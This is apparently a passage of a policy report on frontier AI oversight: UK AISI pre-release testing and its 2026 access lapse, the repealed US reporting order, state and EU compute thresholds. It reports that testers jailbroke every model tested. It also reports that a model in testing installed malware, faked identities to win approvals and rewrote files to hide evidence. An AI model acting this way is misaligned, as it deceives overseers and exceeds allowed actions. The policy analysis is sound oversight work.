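Developers also benefit, because AISI's experts test their safeguards. When AISI finds holes before release, developers can fix them before criminals discover them. AISI has more money for this work than any comparable body. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

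By August 2026, Kanishka Narayan was claiming that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, IBTimes UK reported.

### What AISI learned without legal powers

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the findings. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that can require ten years of experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

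The report also gives the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules. This rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40 times. But the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and some companies' models were better protected than others. AISI can attack every company's safeguards with similar skill and effort, so its comparisons mean more than the developers' own figures.

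The tests sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. In a test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and created fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions, according to Eastern Eye. It then tried to hide the evidence by rewriting files. Nobody had told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

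Eastern Eye's account is second-hand and omits how often the model behaved this way, so it is weak evidence about how Mythos would act in ordinary use. It is better evidence that access is useful, because officials saw the behaviour without waiting for Anthropic to report it.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. More generally, its testing gave ministers information they could act on. In November Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain. According to 10 Downing Street, he had asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks.

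But such access does not replace incident reports, and none of the White House, Bletchley or Seoul commitments set a deadline for telling a government about an accident such as the Hugging Face attack. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

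### How access lapsed in September 2026

Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 three days earlier. It gave access to American government testers but not to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK officials told the Financial Times that the decision was part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

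Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding the model, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic could have said who had the model without saying why. Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's Greek report *ΗΠΑ*.

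At Prime Minister's Questions the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the missing model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help reduce them. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. De Zoete used the same example in his letter, and wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both replies were fair but incomplete, because a tester that sees only some of the leading models can't tell what it is missing in the others.

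On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA carried the report the same day in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI can still test a model after its launch, but its findings then come too late for the developer to fix problems before customers have the model.

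A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had early access to Astra a few weeks earlier, which suggests that the policy was newer or less strict than the official described, unless the US had already finished its own review of Astra.

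President Trump's executive order of June 2026 may help to explain the request, though the official quoted by Politico did not mention the order. It lets developers choose to give the US government early access to a model before they share it with "other trusted partners", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If AISI counts as one of those partners, it would routinely see models later than its American counterpart.

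Burnham and Narayan spent the following weeks trying to regain access. Narayan said that British ministers had raised the matter with the US government and with developers, at King Charles's gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the aim was to "retain" access. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of American policy and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. ITPro wrote that AISI had "once again" gained access to major American models before release.

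Access therefore did lapse for Mythos 5.1, but it is less clear how many other models AISI missed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. The October announcement did not list all the models under test. The one Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot confirm from this that AISI recovered all the access it had lost.

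Reporters asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

The day after his speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI, about how they work together. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had given evidence first about why they left over safety concerns. The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee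 calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

In its November report, the committee concluded that AISI needs the backing of enforceable legal safeguards and recommended a separate regulator with statutory powers. Such powers would help if a developer preferred not to cooperate. They would be less reliable if the White House asked an American company not to cooperate, because the company would have to choose between defying its own government and breaking British law.

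## The US federal reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. British ministers were putting off a similar measure at the time. US officials began collecting information in early 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no comparable federal duty has replaced it.

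An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. It must rest on powers the president already has, and Biden based the new duty on a law from 1950.

### What developers had to tell the government

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The definition covered large models, trained on broad data, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyber attacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if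 its safeguards stopped customers from using these abilities.

Companies had to report on:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and cyber security protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

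The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. A company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had no result to hand over. Section 4.2 also did not require reports of accidents, so officials would have learned of an incident like the Hugging Face attack only if it came up in one of the other reports.

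Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included companies that ran big data centres but trained no models. Officials could have compared these reports with the developers' reports and asked who was using a cluster that no developer had mentioned.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, a model was covered if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days. Real clusters work well below their maximum, so the run would probably take several weeks.

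Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden based this requirement on his emergency powers against foreign cyber attacks, as he explained in a message to Congress published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

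### Whether a defence supply law could support the duty

The duties on developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act, which empowers the president to ensure that American industry can meet the needs of national defence. It lets him demand information and reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The Act expressly allows studies of industry's capacity to support national defence, which it defines broadly enough to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure.

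In September 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), explaining how this law applied to AI. The department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know which companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more development. It also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry, it said, for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

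Critics thought Biden was using the Act for purposes it was not written for. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University described the Act as a Cold War-era law and argued that concerns about wider social harms, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order. This objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, which covered weapons, cyber attacks and theft of model weights and did not mention discrimination or jobs.

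A narrower objection, that safety test results fall outside the Act's power to collect information, is harder to answer. The Act lets the president collect information to administer the Act, which is mainly about supply. The number of companies able to build a large model clearly concerns supply, but whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen concerns public safety, even though the answer matters to the armed forces. Commerce argued that dangerous test results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger. That connection is rather indirect, and the same reasoning could justify regular safety reports from almost any industry with a dangerous product and a military customer.

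The Defense Production Act gave the Commerce Department a stronger legal case for requiring information from AI developers than it would have given for controlling their models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used the Act to survey important industries on topics such as supply chains, finances and research. Section 4.2 of the order extended this practice to AI safety and made the reporting ongoing, but it did not let officials stop a training run. No court ruled on whether the extension was lawful before Trump revoked the order.

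### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published its draft rule on 11 September 2024 and invited comments until 11 October. The rule would have set fixed, recurring dates for the reporting that the order required in general terms.

| What the company had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Email BIS a notice of any large training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
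| Answer the questions BIS sent in reply | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS pointed out the gap |
| Answer further questions to clarify its replies | 7 days, unless BIS granted an extension |
| Confirm that it had no further activity to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

Suppose a company had planned to start a large training run in September. It would have had to report the run in its April notice, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by the end of the month, more than three months before training began. Officials could therefore have asked about security while the company could still improve it.

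Bad news would take longer to reach officials under this routine. If the company discovered on 10 June that another of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. Officials might not learn of the discovery until mid-August unless BIS asked sooner or the company volunteered it. The draft did not link the timing of reports to a model's release, so customers could be using the model by then.

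The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, and BIS added a broad subject, "other information" on safety, reliability and risks to national security. The notice cites section 4.2 of the order for this addition, but the order's list of what developers must report does not include it. This subject would have let officials ask about an accident or a strange result that no standard form covered.

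BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the required speed of the network connecting the machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that they all sit in one data centre. A company could not then have avoided the reporting duty just by spreading its chips over several linked buildings. For models, BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and planned a separate survey for those trained on biological data. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

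BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them wealthy technology firms, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Among five companies, it is 1,000 hours each. Either figure is small for a business that can afford a cluster of this size, though an agency has some incentive to understate the burden of its own rule.

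### What companies reported before the repeal

Some companies reported before the order ended. BIS sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models the order covered. BIS wrote in the draft rule that the survey had collected information on the subjects in section 4.2, and that companies that had answered in full would only need to report changes.

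The public knows very little else about the survey. BIS's notice did not name the companies or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the reports revealed a danger, changed any decision or made anyone safer. The survey is still good evidence that a government can collect this information within three months of deciding to.

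Many of the answers may have concerned plans, since BIS noted in September 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than all or virtually all models in use had reached. The quarterly reports would have become more useful as companies trained larger models, but the reporting never started. In mid-November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal. Two months later, Trump revoked the order on which the rule was based, and BIS never issued a final version.

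### Testing agreements and the June 2026 framework

The federal government now gets most of its information about unreleased models by asking developers for it. In May 2026 CAISI, the federal testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with Britain's AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

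CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies can join the tests, including in classified facilities. These officials may learn more about a model's abilities than they would have from the red-team summaries that Biden's order required. But tests alone do not cover training plans or the security of the weights, which the order did.

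The centre also has no permanent basis in law, and the White House can change its leadership and role. Tom's Hardware reported that one director, Collin Burns, had to leave four days into the job after officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Companies might reasonably share less with a testing body if they think political officials will see the results.

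Trump's June 2026 executive order added the voluntary 30-day review of certain models before release. In May, news reports said the government was considering a compulsory review, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. An early outline of the order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The review covers models that pass a classified test of their cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Using this test avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the review would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. The service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. It noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with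 advanced cyber abilities, so officials do sometimes compel developers in individual cases.

Outsiders can't tell how much information the framework calls for. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not release it or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

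### Federal attempts to override state laws

While the federal government relied on cooperation, states began to write their own reporting laws. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry wanted Congress to override, or "preempt", these laws so that companies would face one set of national rules. The Senate rejected the most sweeping attempt on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

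Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order could not cancel the state laws by itself, and California's reporting law came into force three weeks later.

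One section of the order directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). This could have led to a new federal duty, but the order only required the commission to open a proceeding. A weak national standard could also have left governments with less information than the state laws it replaced.

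The administration had more success with political pressure in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate. Fiefia has since won a senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.

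Pressure failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's president, Matt Schruers, debated Fiefia in December. Schruers said that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. That is a real problem for AI law in general but a weak argument against reporting by frontier developers, since laws like the Utah bill cover only companies training enormous models.

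### Reporting bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by passing a reporting law that also determines what happens to state reporting laws. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected.

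The pair introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The July text would require incident reports but also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version in which the federal rules are a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive.

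The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She may be able to because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But the present bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, and the Democrats have 56 of 100 senators.

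Anthropic's competing draft bill would make the largest developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which ran Biden's survey, and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting. A company that expects regulation has good reason to prefer one federal law that it helped write, but that doesn't make the proposed duties less useful.

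### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". On 29 September 2026, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical weapons. Each also promised to set up an internal team to check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

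The accord creates several new reports, but they go to the company's own board. As Baker Botts describes the accord's four promises, none requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. If an auditor discovered that a developer had ignored a dangerous test result, officials would not learn of it unless someone chose to tell them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement.

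The companies agreed on dates with the White House on 3 December. They are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make these promises easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, at least where a company announces that it has met them.

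Federal officials can still compel information through ordinary investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened one into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. An investigation can go deeper than a routine report, but it normally begins after officials suspect a problem.

The administration may still bring back compulsory reporting. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Under its charter, the group will reportedly consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The report is due in early 2027.

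## Which developers and models are covered

California, New York and Illinois apply their reporting laws to AI models above the same training compute threshold, 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for its most capable class of model is 10^25, and the European Commission can add models that fall below it. The UK has no threshold because it has no reporting duty for frontier developers.

Illinois has the newest of these laws, SB 315. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its transparency and audit requirements start a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

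### The American tests

The states use the same 10^26 figure as President Biden's 2023 order, but they did not copy its lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Their laws cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many different tasks. A specialised model that designs proteins would probably fall outside this definition however much compute its developer used.

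California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Compute that a company intends to use also counts, so a company can be covered months before its training run passes that threshold.

Every frontier developer has some duties, such as reporting serious accidents. The heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards this total, so Google DeepMind would be covered even if its own sales were below the threshold. Money from investors does not count. A new company that had raised $2 billion but had little revenue could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and have only the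 lighter duties.

California's legislators originally set the revenue test at $100 million. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, they raised it to answer opponents' concerns and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also dropped a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to make them. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check this.

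New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The legislature then replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

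### The European test

The EU imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties if the models have "systemic risk". According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market.

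The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Under the Act, EU officials presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

A developer can contest this presumption. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that makes impressive films but can barely write code or answer a question about chemistry. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. In the notification, it can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If its arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the stricter duties apply, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

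The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data and how many businesses use it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

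The rules also cover general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, but their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

### Britain's idea of adjustable thresholds

In its 2024 consultation response, DSIT suggested thresholds that combined compute with tests of a model's capabilities and that the government could adjust quickly as AI advanced. Compute would identify the models likely to be covered before they were trained, and the tests could later exempt a large model found to be harmless or include a small one found to be dangerous.

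This would be more accurate than using compute alone, but companies would not know for certain whether a model was covered until they had built it. Developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score brought new duties. President Trump's voluntary framework already uses a capability test, though only for cyber abilities.

| Regime | Compute test | Other test | Who can change the test |
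|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | The Commission can designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact | Commission |
| California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | State legislature |
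| New York | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | State legislature |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | State legislature |
| UK idea of 2024 | No figure | Capability tests | Never settled |

### How to estimate a model's compute

Engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

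The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU threshold but only about an eighth of the US one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens needs 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

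The first model exceeds the EU threshold by 20%. If its developer had stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, its training compute would have been 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, although the model would probably be almost as capable.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is below every threshold in the table for general-purpose models, even though the model has ten times as many parameters as the first example.

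The formula covers the main training run. The state laws also count any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), so a developer has to keep a running total. The definitions do not specify whether that total includes the computation another model used to write the training data. Cohere, which develops language models, lists uncertainty about how to count operations among its objections to compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

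### Where compute is a poor guide

Even supporters of compute thresholds do not want laws to rely on them alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, rather than as the only basis for deciding which rules apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats compute as a way to find models that may deserve more scrutiny, for example through reporting and testing.

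The EU's system is close to this advice because the Commission can add models and developers can argue for removing them. The American state laws don't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

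More efficient training can put a fixed compute threshold out of date within a few years. If developers needed half as much compute each year to get the same abilities, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take only 5 × 10^25 in 2026. A company could then train an equally capable model without becoming a frontier developer under California law.

Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, and the smaller model can acquire many of the same abilities with much less compute. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. The amended version has no such rule, and California's law never had one.

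Compute used to run a model does not count. Many models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a customer with a large budget may find abilities that the developer never saw in a short test. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in how well they use this extra time.

Cohere adds that companies might try to stay under a threshold without making their models safer, and that regulators might focus too much on large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones. Cohere is a developer and has an interest in the outcome, but both risks are real. The second matters less for reporting than for licensing, because a threshold that covers a harmless model by mistake only makes a wealthy company write some unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since officials may hear nothing about it until someone gets hurt.

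### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and alter them. These laws count a model as deployed once its developer lets outsiders use, modify or copy it. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they meet certain conditions, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

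Responsibility is harder to assign after another company fine-tunes the model. Under the EU's "one-third rule", as the cloud company AWS explains in guidance for its customers, a company that fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. For the model in the first example, that would take more than 4 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 2.8 million hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its maximum speed. A law firm fine-tuning a model to draft its contracts would use far less.

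If a company modifies another developer's model using less than a third of the original training compute, the original developer seems to remain responsible, even though it had no part in the changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the European Commission's guidelines and warns that nobody may end up updating the model's documentation, although new training data can bring new biases and risks. Responsibility may move to the company that modified the model if it sells the altered version under its own name or trademark.

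American law is clearer about companies that use someone else's model without training it. In New York, businesses that only host a model, build an application on it or access it through another company's service are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that its definition could cover small firms that adapt large open models, because those models already exceed the threshold, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Whether it does depends on whose computing counts toward the 10^26 operations. In California and New York, the developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which suggests that the original company's computing does not count toward a small firm's total.

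The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the one the governor signed, is less clear. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold, and it counts the compute for the original run together with that for later changes. A court could still decide that this means the firm's own compute. Even if the opponents' reading is right, a firm with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

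### Internal models and foreign developers

The state laws cover frontier models that are used only inside the company. A large developer must assess the risks of this use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or test it does not count as deployment, so a company can send an unreleased model to AISI without triggering the duties that come with a public release.

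The EU's coverage of internal models is weaker. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that planned to sell a model in Europe would have to notify the Commission once it knew that training would take more than 10^25 floating-point operations, even if training had not finished. But a company that kept its best model for its own researchers might not have to report it in Europe. Such a model could still cause harm, for example by breaking into another company's systems during a test.

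Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US state laws give foreign developers a general exemption. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the California, New York and Illinois laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer worldwide. A Chinese company with customers in California therefore has the same duties on paper as OpenAI.

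### How many models are covered

Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of today's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will be smaller, since a large developer usually trains several models. These figures are approximate because many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

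The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. The threshold would then be a rather broad definition of the most advanced models.

France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold, partly to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in the AI Act, and the Act requires it to do so when advances in technology make an update necessary. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).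 The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

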